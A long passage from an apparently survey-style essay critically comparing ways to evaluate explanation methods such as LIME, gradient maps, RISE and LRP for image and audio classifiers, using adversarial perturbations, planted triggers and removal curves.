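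That doesn't prove the comparison favours AlexNet, because AlexNet may also need larger changes. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks and found AlexNet the most robust, because pushing its output to a chosen wrong class took the largest perturbations. The stronger attack raises AlexNet's flip rate and the network's robustness lowers it, but the published figures do not show which effect is larger.

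AlexNet's low accuracy may matter more than either. The flip test includes pictures that the network had mislabelled before any attack, which make up 43% of the validation set for AlexNet and 23% for Inception v3. Networks tend to assign lower confidence to wrong labels. If the top two classes are nearly tied, a small change anywhere in the picture may swap them, and the test counts any swap.

It is also hard to credit the explainers for such a uniform pattern. Guided backpropagation and LIME work in completely different ways, yet AlexNet comes first and VGG16 second with both. The simplest reading is that AlexNet's label is easier to flip with part of a perturbation, whichever method chooses the part. The ordering of the networks is solid, but it does not show that AlexNet's decisions are easier to explain. One could test that by comparing each explainer with a random choice on the same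 network and checking whether the gap is larger on AlexNet.

### A baseline that may know very little

The explainers look better on images than on audio when compared with the magnitude baseline, which picks the segments where the perturbation is largest. The baseline beat LIME almost everywhere on the singing detector, but all the standard explainers at least roughly matched it on photographs. They slightly outperformed it on AlexNet and Inception v3, while only LIME did so on DenseNet161. Hoedt and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that explainers perform differently in different domains.

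But the attack changed along with the domain. The audio attack penalized the size of the perturbation and the image attack did not, and this difference alone could make a strong baseline weak. The effect of segment j is about Σ δ_p·g_p. If the penalty keeps each change δ_p roughly proportional to its gradient g_p, as it should on the singing detector, this effect is proportional to Σ δ_p², which is what the baseline ranks by. Without the penalty, a sign-step attack changes every pixel by about ε whatever its gradient, so Σ δ_p² is roughly ε² times the number of pixels in the segment, and the baseline ranks segments roughly by size.

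With equal squares, such a baseline would be close to a random choice, and with SLIC segments it would mostly pick the largest ones. In practice some information remains, because a pixel whose gradient changes sign between steps moves back and forth and ends up with a slightly smaller total change than one whose gradient is consistent. How much this helps is unknown for these five networks.

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) give direct evidence that the type of attack matters in this way. They divided pictures into an 8 by 8 grid and measured how much each region helped an attack by repeating the attack with different sets of regions off limits. A region was important if the attacker needed a larger perturbation without it. The important regions usually had the largest changes under a Carlini and Wagner attack, which penalises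 large perturbations, but usually not under a sign-step attack. On one portrait, the sign-step perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, although the important regions were on the face.

Wang and colleagues also found that the two attacks largely agreed on which regions were important, even though they distributed their changes differently. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and the smaller ResNet-18, the average overlap between the attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.68 to 0.76 for importance and from 0.47 to 0.67 for the size of the changes. Each average comes from only ten samples, so the exact figures are rough, but the pattern held for all three networks on all four datasets.

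So although the explainers kept up with the baseline on photographs, that result is weak evidence about their quality. The experiments also don't support the conclusion about domains, because the audio and image tests differed in the attack, the number of segments, the number of classes and the number of LIME trials. Any of these could have changed how LIME compared with the baseline. The team chose the sign-step attack for images to keep the run time down, and the obvious check would be to run the size-penalised attack on ImageNet.

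The paper's practical advice to compare several explainers before trusting one does not depend on the baseline. With SLIC segments, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient by 9 points on ResNet-50 but worse by 3 points on DenseNet161. Testing only one of these networks would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the two methods for the other.

### Better than chance?

The tables have no row for randomly chosen segments, so it is unclear whether 15% with three squares on ResNet-50 is poor or respectable. A weak baseline would matter less if that row were included.

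*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) includes that row in a later test. The test starts with an attacked image, in which every pixel has moved up or down by one brightness level out of 255, and undoes the changes pixel by pixel, beginning with the pixels that the explainer ranks highest. The faster the network's probability for the original class recovers, the higher the score. Averaged over three datasets and five networks, a random order scored 0.28, an edge detector 0.32, integrated gradients 0.49, the plain gradient 0.54 and SmoothGrad 0.56. The random order came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations of dataset and network. The edge detector's low scores count against the idea that finding edges is enough, at least at the level of single pixels.

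So gradient maps do contain information about where a sign-step perturbation takes effect. But the plain gradient has an unusual advantage in this test, because the attack was computed from gradients. By the first-order estimate, undoing the perturbation first at the pixels with the largest absolute gradients is close to the best possible order, so a high score for the plain gradient is partly a result of the test's design. Nieradzik and colleagues also worked with individual pixels and did not include LIME, so their results can't fill the gap in the ImageNet tables.

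Hoedt and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that explainers struggle to find the parts of an input that are relevant to a prediction. The flip rates show that an explainer's top three segments are usually not enough to change the label. Apart from AlexNet, only LIME with SLIC segments on VGG16 had a flip rate above 50%. This doesn't show that the explainers chose badly, because on many pictures there may be no three segments that would have changed the label.

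Trying every set of three would settle this, as it would for the singing detector. Here it would take only 560 runs per picture with 16 squares and 165 with 11 SLIC segments. The share of sets that flip the label, averaged over the pictures, would also give the missing figure for how often a random choice flips it.

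## Planting the cause in a known place

Flip rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which segments could have changed the label. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a region first, changing the input only there, and checking whether the explanation marks that region. The score then measures how well the marked area matches the changed one.

### Attacks confined to one region

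For *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer took 112 photographs themselves, so that none could have been in the training data of the network, Inception v3. They used an algorithm to divide each photograph into regions of similar colour, then attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time. Each attack used an iterative sign-step method with the target label "wolf spider" and left every pixel outside the region unchanged. They discarded failed attacks, which left 608 adversarial examples from at most 1,120 attempts. Many of these examples share a photograph but differ in the attacked region, so an explainer can't do well just by marking the most conspicuous object.

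They scored each explanation with the Jaccard index,

J(P, C) = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|,

where C is the set of attacked pixels, P is the set the explainer marked, and |…| counts pixels. Suppose the attacked region has 100 pixels and the explainer marks 80, of which 60 are inside it. The two sets share 60 pixels and together cover 120, so J = 0.5. An explainer that marks 400 pixels, including the whole region, gets only 0.25. If the picture has 10,000 pixels, a random choice of 80 would score below 0.01.

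LIME ranks segments, so the team compared its top segment with the attacked region, then its top two, and so on up to 20. Each time, they took the same number of pixels from each gradient method. Across the resulting 12,160 comparisons, LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58, where 1 is best. A second measure, the share of all pixels on which the explanation and the attacked region agree, gave nearly the same ranks. It adds little evidence, because when every explainer marks the same number of pixels, both measures depend only on how many of those pixels fall inside the region.

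Göpfert and colleagues conclude that all three explainers did clearly better than random, but they plot the random baseline for only one example. The ranks can't support the claim either, because the ranks of three explainers always average 2, however small the overlaps are. The ranks do show that LIME usually came closest, even though its segments had different borders from the attacked regions, which made a perfect score almost impossible. But the attacked regions were solid patches, which suits LIME because it also marks solid patches.

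All three explainers also marked pixels outside the attacked region. Göpfert and colleagues expected this, because the attack only changes the prediction from one label to another, and pixels elsewhere can still contribute to both. The attacked region therefore reliably shows where the image changed, but it may not include every pixel that supports the new label.

### Keeping only the largest pieces

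Praher and colleagues built a similar test for the singing detector without restricting the attack. As in the magnitude baseline, they added only the k largest of the 20 pieces of each perturbation to the clean spectrogram, with k = 1, 3 or 5. For the excerpts whose label still changed, they used LIME to find the k most important segments. These segments had the same borders as the pieces, so a perfect score was possible.

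LIME picked out a single changed segment in fewer than half of the excerpts, and it rarely found all of them when three or five had changed. Hoedt and colleagues ran the same test on photographs with all 13 explainers. Every explainer missed a single altered segment more than half the time. SLIC segments were slightly easier to find than squares, except on AlexNet. The smoothed gradient methods usually did slightly worse than the standard explainers.

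Neither paper compares these results with chance. An explainer that picks k of n segments at random will find k²/n of the k altered ones on average.

| Altered segments | Sound, 20 segments | Photographs, 16 squares | Photographs, about 11 SLIC segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.27 |

For a single segment, "fewer than half" could therefore still be several times better than chance. The results for larger k on photographs are less encouraging. Hoedt and colleagues report that explainers tended to find one to three of the three or five altered segments, but with five altered SLIC segments, choosing at random would find about two. Chance might also explain why SLIC segments were slightly easier to find, since there are fewer to choose from.

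### Why the 2019 result looks like a success

The two designs are similar, but Göpfert and colleagues ranked explainers against each other, while the later teams counted exact hits. The results don't contradict each other, because LIME could rank first on nearly every photograph and still miss a single altered segment most of the time. The three explainers that Göpfert and colleagues tested also ranked in the same order on Inception v3 when Hoedt and colleagues measured flip rates with SLIC segments.

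The attacks also differ in a way that probably made the later test harder. The 2019 attack altered one region until the network classified the image as "wolf spider", so the changes in that region had to be strong enough to produce the label on their own. A photograph of a flower probably contains little other evidence for a wolf spider. In the singing test, each single segment was what remained of an attack on the whole spectrogram. One remaining segment is most likely to change the label if the detector was already close to undecided, and then the rest of the music matters a great deal.

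Suppose the detector's output for a clean excerpt is 0.49, and altering one segment raises it to 0.53, just above the 0.51 threshold. Another segment contains a violin phrase that sounds a bit like a voice. Replacing the violin segment with a mean value lowers the output by 0.20, while replacing the altered segment lowers it by only 0.06. LIME would therefore rank the violin first. The recovery test would count this as an error, although the detector depends more on the violin.

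It is unclear how many of LIME's misses were of this kind. One could check by hiding each of the 20 segments in turn and seeing whether LIME's first choice was the one that lowered the output most. If it was, LIME correctly identified the segment whose removal had the largest effect, but the test scored it on something else.

### LIME's own fit score

LIME has a built-in quality measure, the fidelity score. It is the coefficient of determination, R², of LIME's linear model, and it measures how closely that model reproduces the network's outputs when segments are hidden. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. Users might reasonably hope that a high score means the explanation is trustworthy.

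Praher and colleagues checked this with the excerpts that had one altered segment. The average score was only slightly higher when LIME picked the right segment than when it picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. They conclude that a user can't tell from the score whether an explanation shows the most relevant segment.

One reason may be that, in the violin example, LIME's linear model could fit the detector almost perfectly and still rank the "wrong" segment first. The score may therefore measure fit well, but it does not reliably show what changed the label.

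### Causes that the network learned in training

Unlike an adversarial attack, a backdoor changes the network itself. The experimenter adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The trained network then works normally on clean images but gives the false label whenever the trigger appears.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used triggers to test seven explainers on 36 backdoored versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, with 100 ImageNet pictures. They drew a box around the area each explainer highlighted and measured the box's overlap with the trigger using the Jaccard formula. They also measured the recovering rate by replacing everything in the box with the original pixels and counting how often the correct label came back.

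The two scores can differ widely. For a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the corner of the picture, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had an average overlap of 0.16 but a recovering rate of 100%. Its box covered the whole trigger and much else. A box that contains all 400 trigger pixels and has an overlap of 0.16 covers 2,500 pixels, about 5% of a 224-by-224 picture. A user looking for the cause might be satisfied with a box that size. But the recovering rate does not penalize size, so a box around the entire picture would get the best possible score.

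Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven methods, LIME, can uncover the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 networks with one false label and on 14 of the 18 with eight false labels. But on the networks with one false label, its average overlap with the trigger was only between 0.31 and 0.57, so its boxes often matched the trigger poorly.

When VGG-16 was tested with large triggers, the plain gradient often marked only the trigger's edges. Restoring those pixels didn't bring back the correct label because the rest of the trigger was enough to cause the error. For a corner trigger, the gradient's recovering rate fell from 73% at 20 by 20 pixels to 24% at 60 by 60. The edges may still have influenced the network, even though restoring them didn't correct the label.

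In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier test could not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. They blended a watermark into images with varied content, so that the network would learn to respond to the watermark itself, and scored individual pixels instead of boxes. They tested nine explainers, but not LIME, on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet pictures. Gradient methods and variants of integrated gradients generally located the trigger better than Grad-CAM and a related method. Using absolute values improved all three gradient methods on all three datasets, which agrees with what Hoedt and colleagues found when converting pixel scores into segment scores.

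More visible triggers were no easier for the explainers to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger easily and so needs less fine-tuning of its weights to respond to it. They also tried nearly invisible triggers that differed from image to image. They left ImageNet out of that experiment because restoring randomly chosen pixels was enough to defeat the attack there, so every explainer would have looked good.

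### Planted shapes and sounds

Another option is to build the dataset so that only one part of each input can reveal the label. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the label. The four trained networks reached about 99% accuracy, which they could only do by using the shapes.

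The team used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, to compare the maps of ten explainers, including LIME, with the true outline of each shape. This assumes that the network uses the whole shape. If the network recognises triangles by one corner, a map that marks only that corner is faithful but gets a low score. For example, a map that evenly marks a quarter of the shape and nothing else scores 0.5.

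In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this assumption on sound. They made clips of ten drum hits each, trained a network to count the kick drums, and divided each clip into 100-millisecond slices. Their score was the AUC, the chance that a slice inside a kick is rated more important than one outside. A random explanation scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Most of a kick's energy comes at the start, and when they counted only the first quarter of a second as correct, the best explainer's score rose to nearly 1. The explainers' ranking stayed the same, so an answer key that marks too much of the clip as correct may still be good enough for comparing them.

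Every explainer scored close to 1 on a network that detects the spoken word "little". Across all five tasks, the best explainer replaced LIME's linear model with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent slices that matter only together. This suggests that some of LIME's errors come from its linear form. The test sets had only 44 to 71 clips per task.

Bolaños and colleagues also planted a misleading clue in emotional speech by adding coughs only to the recordings labelled "happy". They trained a network on this data, and its AUC for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which is good evidence that it had learned to use the coughs. The random-forest explainer located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

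These scores are much better than LIME's results on the singing detector, and the type of cause is a likely reason. Silencing a cough removes the clue and little else, so the explainer and the answer key refer to the same thing. Hiding a segment that contains an adversarial perturbation also removes the music underneath. A good score on coughs is therefore weak evidence of how well an explainer finds subtle changes.

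Gradient methods have had more mixed results on planted sounds. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, mixed household sounds into ten-second clips and compared integrated gradients with the known times of each sound. The average overlap was 0.39, and the highest attribution fell inside the right sound 82.6% of the time, compared with 0.19 and 28.3% for random scores. The overlap depends on the threshold above which a score counts as marking the sound. A network trained on the exact times reached 0.45 in the main comparison and 0.65 with its own best threshold, so 0.39 is not as close to the ceiling as the main comparison makes it look.

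A mismatch can also come from the network. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 artificial sound scenes to test five models that answer questions about audio, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. It assumes the explanations are correct and uses them to judge the models. For most wrong answers, the attributions were concentrated on the right sounds, which the paper interprets as the models locating the evidence but failing to use it properly. Someone testing the explainer could read the same result as a sign that the attributions were wrong. Deciding between these readings requires separate evidence of what the network relies on, such as the jump in performance when Bolaños and colleagues added the coughs.

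## Removing the marked parts of an image

A removal test works on ordinary photographs and networks. Planting a cause lets a tester check an explanation against a known correct answer, but only for inputs or networks that someone has prepared in advance.

### From flipped pixels to an area

Bach and colleagues first ran such a test on images whose pixels had only two possible values, so they removed a pixel by flipping it to the other value. Researchers still call the test pixel flipping, although they now use it on colour photographs too. The tester sorts the pixels from highest to lowest attribution and replaces them one at a time with a fill, recording the score after each replacement and leaving the earlier pixels removed.

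A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 50,000 runs this way. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore removed small regions instead, a procedure they called region perturbation:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k).

Here r_k is the region ranked k-th, and g replaces its contents. The regions were squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and g filled them with random values. The team replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, which make up 15.7% of the image, and repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of the random fill.

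They summarised each curve by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩,

where f is the class score, L is the number of removals and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Each term is the total fall in the score after k removals, so the AOPC is the average fall along the curve. A drop at the first step counts again in every later term, which rewards an explainer for putting the most important region first.

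### Both ends of the ranking

Removing the most relevant parts first mainly tests the top of a ranking. To test the bottom, the tester removes the least relevant parts first. If the ranking is faithful, the score should stay high until many parts are gone. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, run both tests and subtract the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve, so a larger difference is better.

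*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the best-known pair of measures. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, highest attribution first, until none are left, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. A low area indicates a good explanation. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high area is better.

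Insertion is closely related to removing the least relevant parts first. If both tests use the same fill, inserting the top 30% of pixels produces the same picture as removing the bottom 70%, so an insertion curve is a least-relevant-first curve read backwards. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for deletion and insertion, so in their version the match is only approximate.

### Equal areas, different flips

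All these areas measure changes in a score, whereas a label flip rate counts changed labels. The following example shows how far the two can diverge. A network distinguishes only dogs from cats, and two explainers rank the five equal segments of a photograph differently. The table gives the probability of "dog" after each removal.

| Segments removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
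| Explainer A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Explainer B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The two AOPC values are

A: (0 + 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.38 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 6 = 2.50 / 6 ≈ 0.42,

B: (0 + 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.65 + 0.80) / 6 = 2.50 / 6 ≈ 0.42.

The deletion areas are also equal. Joining the points with straight lines gives each end point half weight, so A's area is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.58 + 0.52 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.48 for B.

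But the label changes to "cat" when the probability of "dog" drops below 0.50, which happens at the fourth removal for A and the second for B. A tester who counted label changes after removing two segments would pass B and fail A, while one who compared scores after removing one segment would prefer A.

The minimal deletion set is the smallest set of parts whose removal changes the class:

D* = argmin |D| such that class(x without D) ≠ class(x).

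B's curve proves that the smallest set of segments whose removal changes the label has at most two segments here. It might have only one, because only two of the five segments were removed on their own, and testing the other three would take three more runs. A picture divided into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets, far too many to try. Testers instead remove patches in the order an explainer ranks them and note how many they have removed when the label changes. That number is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set.

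In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report how much of the input had to be removed before the label changed for two convolutional networks. They trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Fong and Vedaldi. On ResNet-50, the label changed after they removed an average of 24% of the input when RISE marked the parts to remove, and 31% when integrated gradients did. On ConvNeXt, a newer design, the averages were 44% for RISE and 53% for integrated gradients.

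On ConvNeXt the areas seem to reverse this order. Insertion minus deletion was 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for RISE, even though integrated gradients needed more removal to change the label. This resembles the example above, but the two measures used different fills. The areas combined a blur for insertion with zeros for deletion, while the flip measure used only zeros. When Møller and colleagues used zeros for both curves, RISE scored 0.27 and integrated gradients 0.19, which agrees with the flip measure. The disagreement may therefore come from the fill and not from the difference between scores and labels.

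### Rankings on older networks

The 2015 comparison covered three explainers: LRP, the plain gradient, and the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus, which projects the network's activity back to the pixels. It used 5,040 pictures from each of ImageNet, SUN397 and MIT Places; the last two contain scenes such as kitchens and streets. LRP had the largest area over the curve on all three datasets, deconvolution came second and the plain gradient last. On SUN397 the gradient did worse than a random order.

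All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test does not favour it, because region perturbation does not use LRP's rule for dividing up the output. That seems fair, but the test puts the gradient at a disadvantage, because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change in a particular direction, while the test overwrites whole squares with random values. The plain gradient did much better when Nieradzik and colleagues undid changes of a single brightness level, which is much closer to what a gradient measures.

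The gap between the explainers and a random order was also much smaller on the two scene datasets than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues suggest that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which squares the tester removes.

In their later review, Samek and colleagues compared LRP, integrated gradients and occlusion, which scores each patch by how much the output falls when that patch is covered. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all three did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients made the score fall by far the fastest at first, but the score then levelled off, while the other two methods kept removing evidence steadily until none was left. Samek and colleagues attribute this to integrated gradients finding the pixels the network is most sensitive to but not the whole pattern it recognises. The dog that lost most of its score while still looking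 intact is an example.

When a curve starts steeply and then flattens, the result depends on where the tester stops. The 2015 test stopped at 15.7% of the picture, and a limit like that would make integrated gradients look better. The deletion test runs the curve to the end, which gives the later flat part much more weight.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion to evaluate their explainer, RISE. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the class probability that the network gives to what remains visible. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding window that covers one square at a time. The four methods rank in the same order on insertion area, from 0.727 for RISE to 0.662 for the sliding window. The result is slightly weaker evidence for RISE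 than it looks, because RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels towards zero, and the deletion test sets pixels to zero.

In the table by Petsiuk and colleagues, insertion areas are better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, but all four explainers have better (lower) deletion areas on VGG16. Their remark that the values are better on ResNet-50, as one would expect from the better classifier, therefore holds only for insertion. A less confident network would produce this pattern, since its probabilities start lower and both areas shrink. Similarly, in the 2015 paper, the AOPC and the accuracy of one small network rose together during training. Areas depend on the network as well as the explainer, so it is only safe to compare areas measured on the same network.

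### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches, and a mechanism called attention lets the internal representation of each patch include information from all the others. The common version ViT-B/16 uses 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Removal tests suit these networks well because the picture is already divided into parts that can be removed.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested explainers for ViT-B/16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Besides deletion and insertion, they tracked the network's accuracy as they removed regions, starting with either the most or the least relevant. The table gives the areas under these four curves, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. It omits two explainers that optimise these measures.

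| Explainer | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Accuracy, most relevant first (low is good) | Accuracy, least relevant first (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.335 | 0.579 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.225 | 0.635 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.215 | 0.648 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.204 | 0.646 |
| Bidirectional attention | 0.160 | 0.596 | 0.196 | 0.679 |
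| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.173 | 0.722 |

The last four rows list explainers made for transformers. LeGrad and bidirectional attention combine gradients with attention, while ViT-CX and TIS measure how the output responds to changes in the patches. TIS, which removes sets of patches, came first in every column. Grad-CAM, which was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks, came last by a wide margin.

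Accuracy depends only on labels, so the two right-hand columns are this study's closest measure to a label flip rate. Deletion ranks the explainers in the same order as accuracy with the most relevant regions removed first, and insertion ranks them in the same order as accuracy with the least relevant regions removed first. The same holds on ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. Whether a test uses scores or labels can decide the result for a single photograph, as it did for explainers A and B, but here the difference averages out over many images.

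If a photograph keeps its label until 20% of it has been removed and never regains it, its accuracy curve is 1 for the first fifth and 0 afterwards, so the area under the curve is 0.20. If labels rarely return, and if accuracy means agreement with the label being explained, the network's predicted label changed after about 17% of the picture was removed in TIS's order and about 33% in Grad-CAM's.

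Su and Luo tested four other explainers on the same network by setting the patches to zero one at a time.

| Explainer | Most relevant first (low is good) | Least relevant first (high is good) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.269 |
| LRP variant | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.382 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers, and AGCAM combines them with gradients. BiCAM, the paper's own method, keeps negative attributions as well as positive ones. BiCAM scores best on the difference, but AGCAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches. BiCAM's lead comes entirely from how it ranks the least important patches, perhaps because sorting the patches that count against the class requires negative values.

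*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better at deletion and more spread-out maps did better at insertion, and it gives this as the reason RISE does so well at insertion. Results in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) fit that explanation. On ViT-B/16, RISE had an insertion area of 0.734, close to the 0.754 of ADAPT-CAM, the paper's new method. On DINOv2, another transformer, RISE had the best deletion area of the older methods at 0.315, but ADAPT-CAM reached 0.104.

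All of these rankings depend on the fill to some extent, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) judged deletion on a ViT too dependent on it to be reliable.

### Better than a random order

Taken at face value, a good removal curve supports the claim that the explainer ranks the parts of an image better than chance for the network and fill tested. The curve uses only the order of the attributions, so it cannot show that a part with twice the attribution has twice the effect. It also does not show that the order is the best possible.

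Even the modest claim requires a comparison with chance. Neither Su and Luo nor Schinagl and colleagues report a random order in their tables, but its expected result can be worked out from their designs. With a random order, starting from either end gives the same curve on average, so the expected difference between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves is zero. Su and Luo found differences of 0.27 to 0.38, and the accuracy columns of the larger study differ by 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 0.55 for TIS, so all of these explainers beat chance. This reasoning does not work for the original version of insertion and deletion, where even a random order could score above zero because a blurred canvas contains information that a black one lacks.

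Some studies do include a random order. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that four explainers beat it on every convolutional network tested with malaria images.

Beating a random order in the deletion test is a low bar, since an explainer can evidently do fairly well on the test while being quite wrong about individual parts. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a network that recognises bird species from separate parts and states how much each part contributed. When the team removed the parts one by one, the rank correlation between the stated contributions and the actual effects was 0.94 for their network and at most 0.34 for its competitors. Yet the best competitor still beat a random order by 12.0 points in the deletion test, compared with 15.7 for the new network.

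Explainers sometimes score worse than a random order. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) reports insertion areas on 2,000 ImageNet pictures in four settings. Occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input each scored below the random order in three of the four. RISE scored at least twice as high as the random order in all four.

Modern transformers are harder to test this way because they can lose much of an image without changing their output much. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 explainers on 10 architectures using Faithfulness Correlation, a related measure that checks whether masking higher-scored regions changes the output more. The scores were indistinguishable from noise, even for explainers that located the object well, which the researchers attribute to the networks' robustness. Full removal curves have an advantage because they continue until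 the network fails, and they still separated the explainers clearly on ViT-B/16.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked the patches of a ViT-B/16 by a score for how strongly each one corresponds to the network's internal summary of the image. Masking more than half of the patches, highest scores first, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scored 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%. The high-scoring patches were mostly background. Used as an explanation, these scores would have ranked the patches in roughly the reverse order of importance, and a removal test would have revealed the error.

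A curve below chance is harder to interpret when neighbouring parts contain the same evidence. *CanopyFormer* (2026) trained a forest-mapping network to direct its attention to forest, and its attention maps became far better aligned with the trees. But removing the 25% of patches with the most attention lowered the forest score by only 12.1%, compared with 33.0% for random patches. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the attention covers the interior of the canopy, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction. If so, the network may well use the marked patches even though it can do without many of them.

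## Removing the marked parts of a sound

A removal test on a photograph takes out pixels or patches, but there are more ways to remove part of a sound. A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers that trace the sound wave, often 8,000 or 16,000 per second. A tester can set some samples to zero, silence a band of frequencies for the whole clip, blank out a block of the spectrogram or cut out a spoken word. Zeroing one sample makes a tiny click that spreads over many frequencies, and removing one frequency alters nearly every sample in the clip.

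A spectrogram's axes measure time and frequency, while both axes of an image measure position. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) lists this as a core difference from images, along with SpecAugment, a common training technique that replaces strips of the spectrogram with zeros. Because a network trained this way has already processed zeroed strips, zeros may be less unnatural for it than black patches are for an image network.

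### Spoken digits

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) ran an early removal test on sound in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*. They recorded 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9 to make AudioMNIST, a dataset of 30,000 short clips. One of their networks classified the digit correctly 92.5% of the time from a waveform of 8,000 samples. They then set samples to zero in random order, from loudest to quietest, or from highest to lowest LRP attribution.

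Zeroing 1% of the signal lowered accuracy to 92% in random order, 85% in order of loudness and 77% in LRP's order. Ordering samples by loudness requires no explanation method, yet it achieved about half of LRP's advantage over random order. This is probably because most versions of LRP multiply a sample's value by a factor that depends on the network, so loud samples tend to get large attributions. Zeroing a loud sample also changes the wave more than zeroing a quiet one.

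A similar network that classified speakers as male or female was much harder to disturb. Its accuracy started to fall only once 60% of the signal had been randomly set to zero. Becker and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on the overall outline of the wave, which survives scattered gaps.

They also shifted the pitch of voices instead of removing parts of the sound. Heatmaps for a spectrogram network had suggested that it recognised a speaker's gender by the pitch of the voice and the overtones just above it. The team stretched or squeezed the frequency axis until male voices had roughly the pitch of female ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 20.3%, so at least three quarters of the predicted labels must have flipped. This is good evidence that the network depends on pitch. However, it tests an idea people formed from heatmaps, so it does not establish that the heatmap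 of any single clip is faithful.

### Samples, frequencies or blocks

The choice of what to remove can change which explainer looks best. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) used a waveform network that recognises the AudioMNIST digits with 96% accuracy. They put a layer in front of it that converts frequencies back into a waveform. The network's output stays the same, but an explainer can score frequencies instead of samples. With a variant of this layer, it can score each frequency in each tenth of the clip.

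For each kind of unit, the team ran a deletion test, which set the highest-scored units to zero first, and an addition test, which started from silence and added the highest-scored units first. They tracked the probability of the correct digit and measured the area under the curve on a scale that gives early changes more weight. Each cell in the table gives the area for deletion (lower is better), then for addition (higher is better).

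| Explainer | Waveform samples | Frequencies | Time-frequency units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.28 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.67 |
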